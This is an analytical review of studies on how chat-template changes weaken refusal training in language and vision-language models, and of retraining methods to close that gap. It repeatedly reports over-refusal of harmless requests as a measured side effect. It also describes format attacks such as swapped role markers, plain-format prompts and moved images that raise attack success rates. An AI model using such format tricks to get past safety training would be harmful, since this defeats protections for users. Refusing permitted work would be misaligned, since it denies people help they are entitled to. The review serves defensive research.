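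Two of the mixed runs show a clearer loss on MT-Bench. The 20% run scored only 5.37 after 5 epochs, about 0.9 below the appendix's figure of 6.28 for the original model, so the choice of data can lower the score even in a short run. Training for longer can lower it too. With the 80% mixture, the score fell from 6.36 after 5 epochs to 5.26 after 20, a drop well outside the noise, and the extra epochs made the model almost no safer in the canonical or plain format. After 5 epochs, the 80% run scored slightly above the original model and had an ASR of 0.6% in plain format. At least for that format, Jiang and colleagues' data include a run with no measurable trade-off, although its ASR under ChatML was still 33.3%.

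Long training on a small, uniform dataset is a plausible cause of the damage in the 20-epoch runs. The model saw each of 312 requests (60% of AdvBench) at least 20 times with the same reply. The constant reply may itself contribute to the damage, since the models in *Refuse without Refusal* refused more harmless requests after training on replies with a fixed opening.

The drop in Vicuna's average score from 6.28 to 6.02 could reflect worse answers or more refusals. A refusal would normally earn about 1 point and lower the average by about 0.07, so four refusals among the 80 questions would account for the whole drop. Jiang and colleagues report no test of over-refusal that could distinguish the two explanations.

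More recent work suggests that over-refusal is the more likely side effect. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 250 AdvBench requests, varying the wording around each request rather than the chat template. Standard refusal training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, only from 70.1% to 67.5%, but it raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound sensitive from 25.7% to 78.9%. In a separate run with only harmful examples, that rate rose to 65.6%, and adding 2,000 ordinary harmless examples raised it further, to 72.7%. So a general benchmark can miss most of the harm, and mixing in harmless data does not reliably reduce it.

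Wu and colleagues also avoided the increase on this model with a different training method. They put the same kinds of wording around harmful and harmless requests, and trained the model to restate the underlying request before answering it. One added loss term penalised the model when its tendency to refuse varied between versions of the same request. Another pushed it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Over-refusal fell to 17.4%, while refusal of harmful requests in altered wording rose from 22.1% to 46.7%. On Llama-3.1 8B, the same method raised over-refusal from 30.9% to 38.9%, so the benefit depends on the model. A developer could apply the same loss to one request rendered in several chat templates, but Wu and colleagues did not try this.

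### The missing control

The ChatBug study includes no model trained on the same refusals, for the same number of epochs, in Vicuna's canonical template alone, so the drop in MT-Bench score could come from any intensive training on a few hundred refusals, whatever their format. Some of the safety gain could also come from the additional training on refusals, since Vicuna had room to improve even in its canonical template.

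SafeDecoding is a rough substitute. Xu and colleagues trained its second model on refusals to 36 harmful queries and don't mention altering the templates. In the ChatBug tests, the method cut the ASR under ChatML to 5.0% but left it at 75.4% in plain format, where the moderator's figure rose. Retraining for 5 epochs instead had a large effect in plain format and a small one under ChatML. Stronger ordinary refusals may therefore be enough when another template still marks the turns, while a missing template needs examples of its own. The comparison is loose because SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens of a reply, and in plain format those tokens may just continue the user's text.

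*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) includes a closer control. Llama-3 8B learned to read requests in a transformed representation, and it failed to refuse 40.3% of the harmful ones. Adding refusal examples in ordinary text lowered the failure rate only to 38.3%, while refusal examples in the transformed representation restored most of the refusals with little effect on usefulness. A newly learned representation is a bigger change than a missing template, so the numbers may not carry over to Vicuna. But they make it more likely that the altered formats, and not just the additional refusals, produced the gain in plain format. Jiang and colleagues could have checked this directly with another training run on the same requests in Vicuna's own template.

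## Vision-language models trained with swapped roles and moved images

The Vicuna experiment did not show whether the model had learned to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar layouts or simply to refuse any request in one. In *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) better separate these two possibilities because they also trained their models to answer harmless requests in every altered layout. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Phi-3.5-vision, three small open vision-language models from 2024 or earlier, which accept images as well as text. The figures below come from the April 2025 preprint, which preceded the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

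### Eight layouts

A vision-language model turns a picture into tokens, and its chat template has a placeholder that fixes where they go. Phi's template puts the placeholder at the start of the user's message. Shayegani and colleagues tried two other positions and left the image out in a third variant. Counting Phi's default, this makes four placements, and they combined each with normal or swapped role markers. The table uses the notation from the first section, with v for the image.

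| Image | Normal role markers | Swapped role markers |
|---|---|---|
| None | b u m e b a | b a m e b u |
| Usual place | b u v m e b a | b a v m e b u |
| After the request | b u m e v b a | b a m e v b u |
| After the last header | b u m e b a v | b a m e b u v |

With normal markers, the first row is the canonical template without an image, and the second is the canonical template with one. The other six layouts alter that template. All eight contain the same request text, m.

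Moving the image keeps the speaker labels correct but puts image tokens where they did not appear in training. Swapping the markers attributes the request to the assistant and ends the prompt with a user header, so the natural continuation is the user's next message. Shayegani and colleagues argue that safety training covers only what a model writes as the assistant, so it does not stop the model from writing harmful text as the user.

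### The paired objective

Training minimises the following sum over the model's weights θ:

J(θ) = Σ ℓ(θ, f(h), R) + Σ ℓ(θ, f(g), A)

The first sum runs over every harmful request h in every layout f, and the second does the same for every harmless request g. R is a refusal, A is a helpful answer, and ℓ is the standard language-modeling loss. All eight layouts have equal weight, so the two that use the canonical template make up a quarter of the total.

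The second sum guards against the model learning to refuse anything in an odd layout, because harmful and harmless requests are almost equally common in every layout. The team also paired each prompt at random with a harmful or harmless image, so that the model could not use the image to decide whether to refuse.

The 4,994 harmful requests came from a dataset that another team had built for an earlier defence, and the 5,000 harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. An 80:20 split left 7,995 requests for training and 1,999 for validation. The paper doesn't report how many rendered examples the model was trained on, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know. The objective calls for all eight layouts of each request, which would make 63,960 training examples and about 2,000 steps at the batch size of 32. Using one layout per request would give only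 about 250 steps.

Shayegani and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRA, rank 8, learning rate 10⁻⁴) on the language part of each model, which they kept in 4-bit precision to save memory. They left the vision encoder unchanged. They trained for one epoch because longer preliminary runs overfitted, whereas the safest version of Vicuna had needed 20 epochs on a few hundred requests.

### Harmful requests before and after training

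The test requests came from AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (200), not from the training dataset. The Vicuna experiment took both its training and test requests from AdvBench, so this is a better test of whether refusal extends to new requests. Each ASR below is the mean of two measures, refusal matching and the judgement of Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. It is also averaged over seven layouts, which exclude the canonical template without an image.

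| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 21.25% | 0.00% | 31.64% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.04% | 2.60% | 74.07% | 5.89% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 47.38% | 2.31% | 49.79% | 5.36% |

These averages combine very different starting points. The next table gives the AdvBench rates by layout, before and after training, using Llama Guard alone.

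| Layout | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 0.8% → 0% | 26.7% → 4.2% | 5.8% → 6.9% |
| No image, swapped | 7.5% → 0% | 66.4% → 1.9% | 61.4% → 5.4% |
| Usual place | 6.2% → 0% | 59.0% → 5.2% | 1.4% → 3.5% |
| Usual place, swapped | 26.0% → 0% | 69.2% → 5.6% | 55.6% → 3.1% |
| After the request | 7.7% → 0% | 85.0% → 3.3% | 3.7% → 3.3% |
| After the request, swapped | 30.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 6.4% | 61.9% → 3.3% |
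| After the last header | 31.7% → 0% | 66.7% → 5.4% | 51.0% → 1.9% |
| After the last header, swapped | 32.0% → 0% | 71.7% → 6.5% | 58.3% → 3.7% |

Phi is the clearest case of a format gap. It was fairly safe in its canonical template, but its ASR rose above 50% whenever the role markers were swapped or the image came after the last header. Qwen stayed fairly safe when the role markers were swapped or the image came after the request, but combining the two changes raised its ASR to 30%. But swapping does not always make a model less safe, since it lowered Qwen's ASR from 17% to 4% on HarmBench without an image.

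LLaVA was unsafe to begin with, even in its canonical template. Its language model is a version of Vicuna, which had weak safety training, and learning to process images can weaken refusals further. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) reports that Llama-2 Chat 7B's average attack success rate rose from 10.4% to 54.4% after this kind of training, even though the training data was safe. Much of LLaVA's improvement therefore comes from ordinary safety training that it had lacked.

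Some of the starting rates also count replies that did little harm. When LLaVA received swapped markers and an image after the request, refusal matching gave an ASR of 93.5%, twice Llama Guard's figure. One printed example suggests why. Phi was asked to write a fake news story inciting racial hatred but wrote about a ban on guns, probably because the attached picture showed firearms. Refusal matching would still count this reply as a successful attack.

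The picture can affect Llama Guard's verdict too. In the last layout in the table, a picture of flowers lowered the original LLaVA's rate from 71.7% to 45.6%, though the averages for the two pictures are close and Shayegani and colleagues found the results nearly identical. After training, the choice of picture made little difference to the averages. Neither test picture was in the training pool, so the improvement at least carried over to new images.

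The two measures still give different results for the retrained models. In the canonical template without an image, every reply from the retrained LLaVA contained a stock refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard marked 4.2% as unsafe. Either Llama Guard wrongly flagged safe replies, or some replies opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. The average ASR after training, measured by Llama Guard alone, was 4.9% for LLaVA and 3.4% for Phi, somewhat higher than the combined figures.

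Phi also showed no improvement in its canonical template with an image when scored by Llama Guard. With the firearms picture, its rate rose from 1.4% to 3.5% on AdvBench and from 2% to 6% on HarmBench. The rises were smaller with the flowers, and the rate fell when measured by refusal matching, so this is weak evidence that training made Phi less safe. It does mean that Phi's large average gain came from the altered layouts. In the canonical template without an image, which the averages leave out, Phi's Llama Guard rate rose slightly on AdvBench but fell from 20.5% to 13.5% on HarmBench.

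As with Vicuna, the study lacks a model trained on the same requests in the canonical template alone. This comparison would matter most for Phi, which already refused well in that template. If training on the canonical template alone improved Phi's refusals under swapped markers just as much as training on varied layouts, the variation would have been unnecessary.

### Harmless requests and visual questions

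Shayegani and colleagues measured over-refusal on 520 Alpaca requests held out of training. They also tested the models on VQA-V2, a set of questions about pictures. The percentages in the table are over-refusal rates.

| Model | Canonical, no image | Canonical, with image | Mean of six altered layouts | VQA-V2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 3.5% → 2.1% | 8.3% → 4.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 81.53 → 81.73 |
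| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.9% → 5.0% | 3.1% → 5.6% | 2.1% → 5.5% | 67.88 → 63.07 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 1.9% → 6.0% | 7.5% → 7.1% | 10.5% → 8.0% | 62.88 → 71.92 |

The harmless half of the objective seems to have served its main purpose, since no model came close to refusing everything in an altered layout. Qwen and Phi refused fewer harmless requests in those layouts than they had before training. Training also made Phi less likely to answer harmful requests. With swapped markers and the image after the last header, the original Phi had refused 15.4% of harmless requests and given harmful replies to more than half of the harmful ones.

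Over-refusal fell in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and layout and rose in the other 12, including all eight for LLaVA, so the paper overstates the improvement when it describes over-refusal as falling in most cases. In the canonical template without an image, Phi's refusals rose from 10 to 31, a change too large to attribute to chance. That layout matters more to most users than the six altered ones.

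Alpaca is also an easy test because its requests are mostly ordinary tasks and the harmless training examples came from the same collection. A model could tell ordinary tasks from requests about bombs or identity theft by vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues found that after standard refusal training, Qwen2.5 refused far more harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive. The Alpaca test would probably miss a similar change here.

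LLaVA lost 4.8 points on VQA-V2, which the paper calls minimal, while Phi gained 9.0. It is hard to attribute Phi's gain to better safety. VQA-V2 normally compares a model's answers with short human answers, so a change in the length or style of Phi's replies could raise its score without improving its visual understanding. A separate reward model that scores reply quality also rated Phi slightly higher after training and LLaVA slightly lower.

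The training data may help explain LLaVA's loss. Every image was paired at random with a text request, so no example rewarded the model for using the image, and some adapters may have learned to use images less. Adding ordinary questions about images to the training data would test this explanation and might prevent the loss.

Only one VQA-V2 accuracy is reported for each model, presumably for the canonical template. Moving an image can affect accuracy even without safety training. Gan (2026) found in *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* that open models do best when the image comes before or after all the text, and much worse when it comes between parts of the text. A model may therefore refuse correctly when the image is moved but answer visual questions badly.

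The study does not test multi-turn conversation or instruction following, so it has no result to compare with the drop in Vicuna's MT-Bench scores after retraining. Role markers matter most in multi-turn conversations, where the model needs them to tell its own earlier statements from the user's. Training on single requests with swapped markers could weaken that ability, and neither Alpaca refusals nor questions about pictures would show it.

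### Whether refusal now depends only on content

Both versions of the paper describe the retrained models as attending only to the content of the query. In their conference slides for *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, Shayegani and Shahariar (2026) similarly describe the aim as teaching the model to decide by content rather than structure. However, the 2025 experiment used the same eight layouts for training and testing, so the models could have learned each layout separately.

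The team could easily have run a held-out test by training on swapped markers and moved images separately, then testing the combinations, which had been especially dangerous for Qwen. An image in the middle of the request, plain format or another model's template would each be a harder test. According to Papernotes' unofficial summary of the ICLR version of *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, the appendix covers more models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and briefly discusses layouts absent from training. The 2025 results can't show whether the training generalises, because that depends on how well the models do in those layouts.

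Even in the trained layouts, the retrained models' responses still depended on layout as well as content. Llama Guard judged 13.5% of Phi's replies to HarmBench requests harmful in the canonical template without an image, but only 2.5% when the firearms picture followed the last header and 7.0% when the flowers picture did. Qwen refused 3.1% of the harmless requests when the markers were swapped and the picture was in its usual place. It refused 6.7% of the same requests, with the same picture, when the markers were normal and the picture followed the request. These differences are much smaller than the original gaps between formats.

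For a vision-language model, the picture is also part of the content. The request "how do I make this?" is harmless beside a photograph of bread but harmful beside one of a bomb. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* reports a real case in which a picture of money led a model to explain counterfeiting. AdvBench and HarmBench requests, however, are harmful in their words alone, and the random pairing taught the models that the picture never affects whether to refuse. A better training set would include requests whose harm depends on the image, with the correct replies changing to match.

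The study also combined swapped markers with eight established jailbreaks, which disguise or reword a request. The 2025 paper reports that this raised the original Qwen's average ASR across the two measures from 35.7% to 54.5%. The ICLR slides give the same first figure but 84.1% for the second, with no explanation for the difference. The 2025 paper reports these rates only for the original models. Leong and colleagues predict that refusal is harder to disrupt when a model relies less on the template. Running the retrained models on the same jailbreaks in the canonical template would have tested this. Shayegani and colleagues found that the altered layouts moved the original models' activations away from the refusal direction, which helps explain why those models failed but doesn't test the prediction.

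### What to say under a user marker

The training assumes that the correct reply to a request is the same whichever role the last header names. This is reasonable for harmful requests, because instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous in either voice. But the retrained models' refusals under a user header were still in the assistant's voice. Qwen, for instance, declined to write a misleading article and explained that it could not write something without a factual basis. Other refusals ended by offering help with something else, which a user would not normally say to an assistant.

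The harmless half of the objective teaches the same habit. When a question about baking a cake appears in the assistant's turn, followed by a user header, training teaches the model to reply with a recipe. A model that took the markers literally would write what a person might say after an assistant asked about baking, which could be an answer or a question about why the assistant wanted to know. Both are valid predictions of the next turn, but the training counts only the direct answer as correct.

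Some developers want models to write user turns. Magpie, for example, generates synthetic conversations by adding a user header and letting the model continue. Shayegani and colleagues first noticed the problem while generating conversations this way. In their example, Llama-3.1 8B wrote both sides of a conversation that began with a question about cheating on taxes. The assistant kept refusing, and the simulated user became manipulative and insulting.

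Shayegani and colleagues treat the simulated user's rudeness as a sign that the user role is poorly aligned. It could equally be a fair prediction of how a frustrated person behaves, and a developer testing an assistant's patience would want a simulator that can reproduce it. As they warn, such a conversation could still do damage if it entered training data unfiltered. But the ASR measures a different problem, in which a model writes out harmful instructions because the header names the user.

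Their method removes both kinds of behaviour by teaching the model to answer as the assistant under either header, which may leave it unable to simulate users well. An alternative would be to keep the markers' meaning and change the target reply. Under a user header, the model would still write as a user but withhold harmful instructions, for example by having the user object to the request. The training examples would be harder to write, because a plausible user turn depends on the conversation before it. This approach would also need a different test of harmless behaviour, because a model writing as a user would often not answer an Alpaca request.

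## Reasoning models trained with the template hidden

Jiang and colleagues rewrote the template around each request, and Shayegani and colleagues rearranged it. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) left the text unchanged but kept reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, from attending to the template during part of training. They also trained a model on the same requests and replies without hiding the template, a comparison that both earlier experiments lacked.

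### What counts as the template

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B and two Qwen models, 7B and 14B, into which DeepSeek had distilled its R1 reasoning model. For the DeepSeek models, the wrapper around a request has two layers, which Liu and colleagues call the pre-training template and the post-training template. The pre-training template consists of a start-of-text marker, a user marker before the request and an assistant marker after it. The post-training template is a paragraph of ordinary English describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant puts its reasoning and its answer in separate tags.

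For the safety tests, the team compared each templated request with the same request in plain format.

In one printed example, a user asks for fake reviews of a phone repair shop and its rival. STAR-1, an existing safety-trained model, refused the request in the template. In plain format, its reasoning began by continuing the user's message with a concern about spam filters, and the model then complied. The DeShortcut-Align model also began with a sentence in the user's voice, but then analysed the request and refused. Without the header, the model still seems to have mixed up the user's turn with its own, but this no longer prevented the refusal.

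### Shortcut learning and the three phases

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but the stars always appear in two corners of the image and the moons in the other two, so the network learns to classify by position. It does well on new images with the same arrangement but performs at chance when the shapes move. A test set that keeps the arrangement can't reveal the problem, and a safety test in the canonical template has the same limitation.

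Liu and colleagues argue that refusal training offers a model two shortcuts: the template itself, and words such as "exploit" that are common in harmful requests. Their evidence comes from tracking a model through ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt, four in this case, and a judge scores them. Each reply gets an advantage,

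A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training makes replies with positive advantages more likely.

During the first 40 steps, the reward and the over-refusal rate rose and the format gap widened. The team infers that the model was learning to link the template with refusing. From step 40 to 100, the gap narrowed while over-refusal kept rising, which they attribute to keywords. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the policy loss shrank sharply, so the model had little left to learn from.

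They compare this last phase to an effect that *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes. Once a network has learned one feature quickly, examples with that feature produce little error, so little signal remains for learning anything else. In that paper's demonstration, a slight shift in the data let a network separate two classes along one axis, and the network then ignored the other axis. Longer training and several kinds of regularisation didn't change this.

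GRPO can also stall more directly, because the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its responses get the same score. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0 give advantages of about 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, but four scores of 1 give advantages of zero, whether the model refused for a good reason or a bad one. The reward is a more reliable sign of this than the policy loss, because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the loss can be close to zero even when its gradient is large.

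I find the first two phases less convincing as evidence of two separate shortcuts. The standard GRPO run apparently contained only harmful prompts, so a model could earn full reward by refusing everything. It would probably learn this first in the training format and later in plain format, so the gap between the two formats would widen and then narrow without any switch from template to keywords. By the end, the 7B model failed to help fully with 94.67% of 150 harmless requests that reused the vocabulary of harmful ones. It also failed on 59% of the harmless requests in OKTest, so keywords may have added to the failures but don't explain all of them.

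The shortcut account also has a gap. Grass is a useful clue to cows because other animals are often photographed elsewhere, but a chat template surrounds harmless requests as well. The rule "refuse when the template is present" fits the data only if nearly every training example is a refusal. The team's mathematical sketch makes this assumption, under which a nearly constant feature (the template) can account for a nearly constant target (refusal).

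A model can learn to refuse only when the request is harmful and the template is present. Harmless requests in the canonical template are consistent with this rule, and only examples of refusing harmful requests without the template contradict it. The rule is closer to the template-anchored safety that Leong and colleagues described. If a model has learned it, adding harmless examples should not close the format gap.

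### Two passes over each example

The fine-tuning method starts with a harmful request in its normal template, X, and a safe reply, y, which includes both reasoning and refusal. The model processes X, and the software computes the usual loss on y. The model then processes the same tokens again with an attention mask, so that no position can draw information from the template tokens. Call this version X′. The software computes the loss on the same reply and adds a fraction of it to the first loss:

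L = −log p(y | X) − α log p(y | X′)

The hidden tokens include the assistant marker and the marker that opens the reasoning. With the default α of 0.5, the loss is divided by 1.5, which gives the canonical template a weight of two thirds and the hidden-template version one third. The second term, the loss on the hidden-template version, is format augmentation with one altered format. Liu and colleagues call it consistency regularisation, but it doesn't compare the model's two predictions directly.

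The fine-tuning data had 1,000 harmful requests and 627 harmless ones. Training ran for five epochs, and the masked pass began in the third.

The masked pass covered only the harmful requests, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever the format looks odd. The fine-tuning results can't rule this out, because the team reports one over-refusal rate for each test set and no separate figure for plain format.

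### The reinforcement learning version

In reinforcement learning, the model supplies its own replies. It writes four replies to the normally templated prompt, and GPT-4o scores them. For a harmful request, a reply earns half a point for safe reasoning and half for a safe answer. Replies that score above 0.8, which in practice means full marks, pass a safety gate. The model then learns to produce the same reply with the template hidden. The total loss is

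L = L_pg + β · KL + λ′ · G · (−log p(y | X′))

where L_pg is the policy loss, KL penalises drift from the original model, and G is 1 for a reply that passes the gate and 0 otherwise. Without the gate, the method would reinforce harmful replies in a second format.

The weight λ′ is normally 0.1, but the software lowers it when the weighted consistency loss exceeds ten times the policy loss. If the consistency loss is 2 and the policy loss is 0.01, the weighted term is 0.2, or 20 times the policy loss, so the software halves λ′ to 0.05. This cap no longer applies once the policy loss falls below 0.001. At a policy loss of 0.0005, the term would contribute its full 0.2, which is 400 times the policy loss. Some steps late in training may therefore amount to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own approved replies with the template hidden.

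Unlike the fine-tuning version, this one also covers harmless requests, at least in the published pseudocode. A reply to a harmless request gets the full score if it helps and recognises why the request might look sensitive. The model is therefore trained both to refuse and to help with the template hidden, so it should be less likely to learn to refuse just because the template is missing.

The 7B run used 400 harmful and 220 harmless prompts in batches of 8, or a little under 80 steps per pass. The masked loss started on the second of two passes. The format gap widened at first, then narrowed quickly once the masked loss began.

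### Masking compared with rewriting

With masking, a developer doesn't have to choose alternative templates, and both versions of an example have the same tokens in the same positions. But masking can only simulate the absence of markers, while text-level augmentation, as in the Vicuna experiment, can include another model's markers or swapped roles.

Masking the template doesn't perfectly simulate plain format either. The hidden tokens keep their places, and the model still produces the first token of its reply from the last template position, where the marker's own embedding remains. In plain format, it produces that token from the last word of the request. Training on masked templates never includes this case, which may be why the DeShortcut-Align model began its reply to the fake-review request in the user's voice. The plain-format test is therefore a mild test of generalisation, because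 the training format is similar to plain format but not identical.

Liu and colleagues don't report results with foreign templates or swapped role markers. They also don't remove parts of the template separately, whereas *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) does so in its tests of distilled models.

Consistency training usually rewrites the prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a clean request, then trained it to give the same answer when jailbreak text or a misleading opinion surrounded the request. They argue that the answers must come from the model being trained, because replies from an older model can lower its abilities or teach it outdated rules. In their sycophancy tests, training on older replies gave worse results than training on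 fresh ones in almost every comparison. By this standard, the fixed replies in DeShortcut-Align's fine-tuning version carry a risk that the reinforcement learning version avoids.

Fresh replies don't always help, however. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used the same method on five models, and the average attack success rate on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, went from 35% to 36%. Training the attention patterns to match between clean and wrapped prompts lowered the average to 27%, although the rate for Qwen3-4B rose from 6% to 27%.

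Gautam and colleagues also give a reason for caution about explanations based on attention. They had expected models to comply when jailbreak text drew attention away from the request, but it drew away about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Their jailbreaks are not chat templates, so the result may not apply to templates. Still, Liu and colleagues didn't measure attention to the template, and better refusals after training with a mask don't show that it fell.

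### Harmless contrast examples

Hiding the template does not stop the model from relying on keywords, so the method has a second component. It masks each token of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the probability of refusal changes, averaged over the bare, marked and fully templated forms. It keeps up to 15 of the most influential tokens. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request containing them, and DeepSeek-R1 answers it. For example, a request for insider trading tips was turned into one about presenting unpublished market research at a conference.

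The choice of words seems to matter less than having harmless examples at all. On the 7B model, contrast examples built around the most influential words lowered over-refusal from 48.67% to 28.00%, and those built around random words lowered it to 35.33%. The random version was less safe, however, with a defence rate about 5.6 points lower. The team didn't try ordinary harmless instructions.

### Results on three models

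The defence rate is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't comply with, as judged by Llama Guard (100% minus the ASR). The table averages it over three sets: 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, 313 StrongREJECT requests reworded by two attack methods, and 370 harmful requests from real conversations in WildChat. Over-refusal counts any reply to a harmless request that falls short of full help, and is averaged over three sets of 100 requests. The reasoning score averages two coding tests, a mathematics test and MMLU.

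| Model | Training | Defence, template | Defence, plain | Gap | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Standard fine-tuning | 90.20 | 77.37 | 12.83 | 48.67 | 62.13 |
| 7B | DeShortcut fine-tuning | 86.11 | 82.54 | 3.57 | 33.67 | 62.83 |
| 7B | Standard GRPO | 99.91 | 93.37 | 6.54 | 74.33 | 63.85 |
| 7B | DeShortcut GRPO | 97.07 | 93.44 | 3.63 | 31.00 | 65.80 |
| 14B | Standard fine-tuning | 95.37 | 87.82 | 7.55 | 45.00 | 67.52 |
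| 14B | DeShortcut fine-tuning | 88.63 | 84.66 | 3.97 | 22.67 | 70.30 |
| 14B | Standard GRPO | 99.53 | 87.88 | 11.65 | 42.33 | 73.94 |
| 14B | DeShortcut GRPO | 95.01 | 91.32 | 3.69 | 20.33 | 76.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard fine-tuning | 94.81 | 79.00 | 15.81 | 43.00 | 75.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeShortcut fine-tuning | 88.13 | 75.22 | 12.92 | 27.67 | 78.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard GRPO | 99.55 | 86.09 | 13.46 | 34.00 | 77.72 |
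| Qwen3-4B | DeShortcut GRPO | 98.29 | 92.92 | 5.38 | 18.67 | 78.45 |

The gap is smaller in all six comparisons, but a gap can shrink either because the model becomes safer in plain format or because it becomes less safe in its template. On the 7B fine-tuned model both happened: defence rose 5.2 points in plain format and fell 4.1 points in the template. On the 14B and Qwen3-4B fine-tuned models, plain-format defence fell by 3.2 and 3.8 points, and the gaps narrowed only because defence fell further in the template.

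GRPO gave better results. Plain-format defence rose by 3.4 points on the 14B model and 6.8 on Qwen3-4B. It barely changed on the 7B model, so the gap narrowed from 6.54 to 3.63 because the model became less safe with the template. However, the 7B model also refused far fewer harmless requests, an improvement the gap doesn't measure.

Before this training, the 7B model's defence rate was 46.42% in the template and 45.20% in plain format. Standard fine-tuning raised it by 44 points in the template and 32 in plain format, so most of the new refusals carried over to plain format without format augmentation.

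Llama Guard is less accurate on replies from unsafe models than on replies from safe ones. On 150 sampled replies from a base model, it agreed with a human expert 77% of the time and gave a defence rate of 54%, compared with the expert's 65%. For the DeShortcut-Align model, agreement was 99%. The plain-format rates of the weaker models are therefore the least certain figures in the table.

### Which component moves which number

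The comparisons above change two things at once. Liu and colleagues separated them on the 7B model by training with each component alone.

| Training | Components | Defence, template | Defence, plain | Gap | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Neither | 90.20 | 77.37 | 12.83 | 48.67 | 46.49 |
| Fine-tuning | Contrast examples | 85.86 | 71.50 | 14.35 | 28.00 | 40.91 |
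| Fine-tuning | Masking | 91.06 | 86.24 | 4.82 | 48.00 | 39.60 |
| Fine-tuning | Both | 86.11 | 82.54 | 3.57 | 33.67 | 40.61 |
| GRPO | Neither | 99.91 | 93.37 | 6.54 | 74.33 | 43.91 |
| GRPO | Contrast examples | 98.40 | 85.46 | 12.94 | 28.67 | 45.17 |
| GRPO | Masking | 99.27 | 96.62 | 2.64 | 70.00 | 39.69 |
| GRPO | Both | 97.07 | 93.44 | 3.63 | 31.00 | 45.03 |

Masking improves refusal in plain format. Used alone in fine-tuning, it raised the plain-format defence rate by 8.9 points and the in-template rate slightly. When both runs included contrast examples, masking added 11.0 points to the plain-format rate in fine-tuning and 8.0 in GRPO. These are the clearest results in the study because the data is the same with and without the mask.

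The contrast examples reduce over-refusal, but they also cause most of the loss of safety. In fine-tuning, they lowered defence by 4.3 points in the template and 5.9 in plain format. The fall from 90.20 to 86.11 under the full method therefore comes from teaching the model to help with sensitive-sounding requests rather than from hiding the template. This may also explain the 14B and Qwen3-4B results, where masking perhaps recovered only part of the safety lost to the contrast examples, but the team didn't run the components separately on those models.

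The contrast examples also widened the format gap, from 12.83 to 14.35 points in fine-tuning and from 6.54 to 12.94 points in GRPO. The conditional rule fits these results better than a habit of refusing whenever the template appears, since harmful requests with the template hidden closed the gap. If the models had learned that habit, harmless examples with the template should have weakened it and narrowed the gap.

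Besides format, the runs with and without masking differ in how heavily they weight harmful requests. The second pass gives these requests 1.5 times their previous weight, so some of the benefit might come from more refusal training. I doubt this explains much of it, because masking alone barely changed over-refusal or defence in the template, and extra refusal training would normally raise both.

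The extra weight might explain a smaller effect, the rise in over-refusal when the team added masking to the contrast examples. Over-refusal rose from 28.00% to 33.67% in fine-tuning and from 28.67% to 31.00% in GRPO. The fine-tuning increase is only 17 replies out of 300 harmless requests and could be chance.

### Costs in ordinary use

The drop in MMLU on the 7B fine-tuned model, from 46.49 to 40.61, is harder to attribute to either component. Each one alone caused a similar drop, and combining them didn't make it larger. In GRPO, masking alone lowered the score by 4.2 points, but with both components the score was slightly above the standard run's. The 14B fine-tuned model lost 2.5 points and Qwen3-4B gained 0.3, so the method doesn't seem to cause a large loss in general.

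The 7B loss does not show in the average reasoning score, which rose from 62.13 to 62.83 because the mathematics and coding scores improved, including a gain of 4.9 points on the coding test HumanEval. A developer who needs a model with broad knowledge should check MMLU separately. None of the tests measures how well the model follows detailed instructions or holds a conversation over several turns.

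A heavier weight on the masked loss strengthens refusal in plain format. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.0 in fine-tuning, plain-format defence on the 7B model rose from 80.2% to 82.5% to 86.3%. The MATH-500 score fell from 91.4 to 90.4, a difference of five out of 500 mathematics problems. An α of 1.0 looks better than the default on these figures, but they don't measure over-refusal. In GRPO, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased plain-format defence to 97.0% and lowered the MATH-500 score from 92.4 to 88.6.

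The most reliable fine-tuning result comes from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which the team trained with three random seeds. Mean plain-format defence rose from 61.5% to 73.3%, while defence in the template stayed at about 85%. Over-refusal fell from 34.11% to 27.89%, and the reasoning average rose by 2.5 points. The gap in defence between the two formats halved, from 23.80 to 11.92 points, and the ranges across seeds didn't overlap. But 12 points is still a large gap for a method meant to detach refusal from the template.

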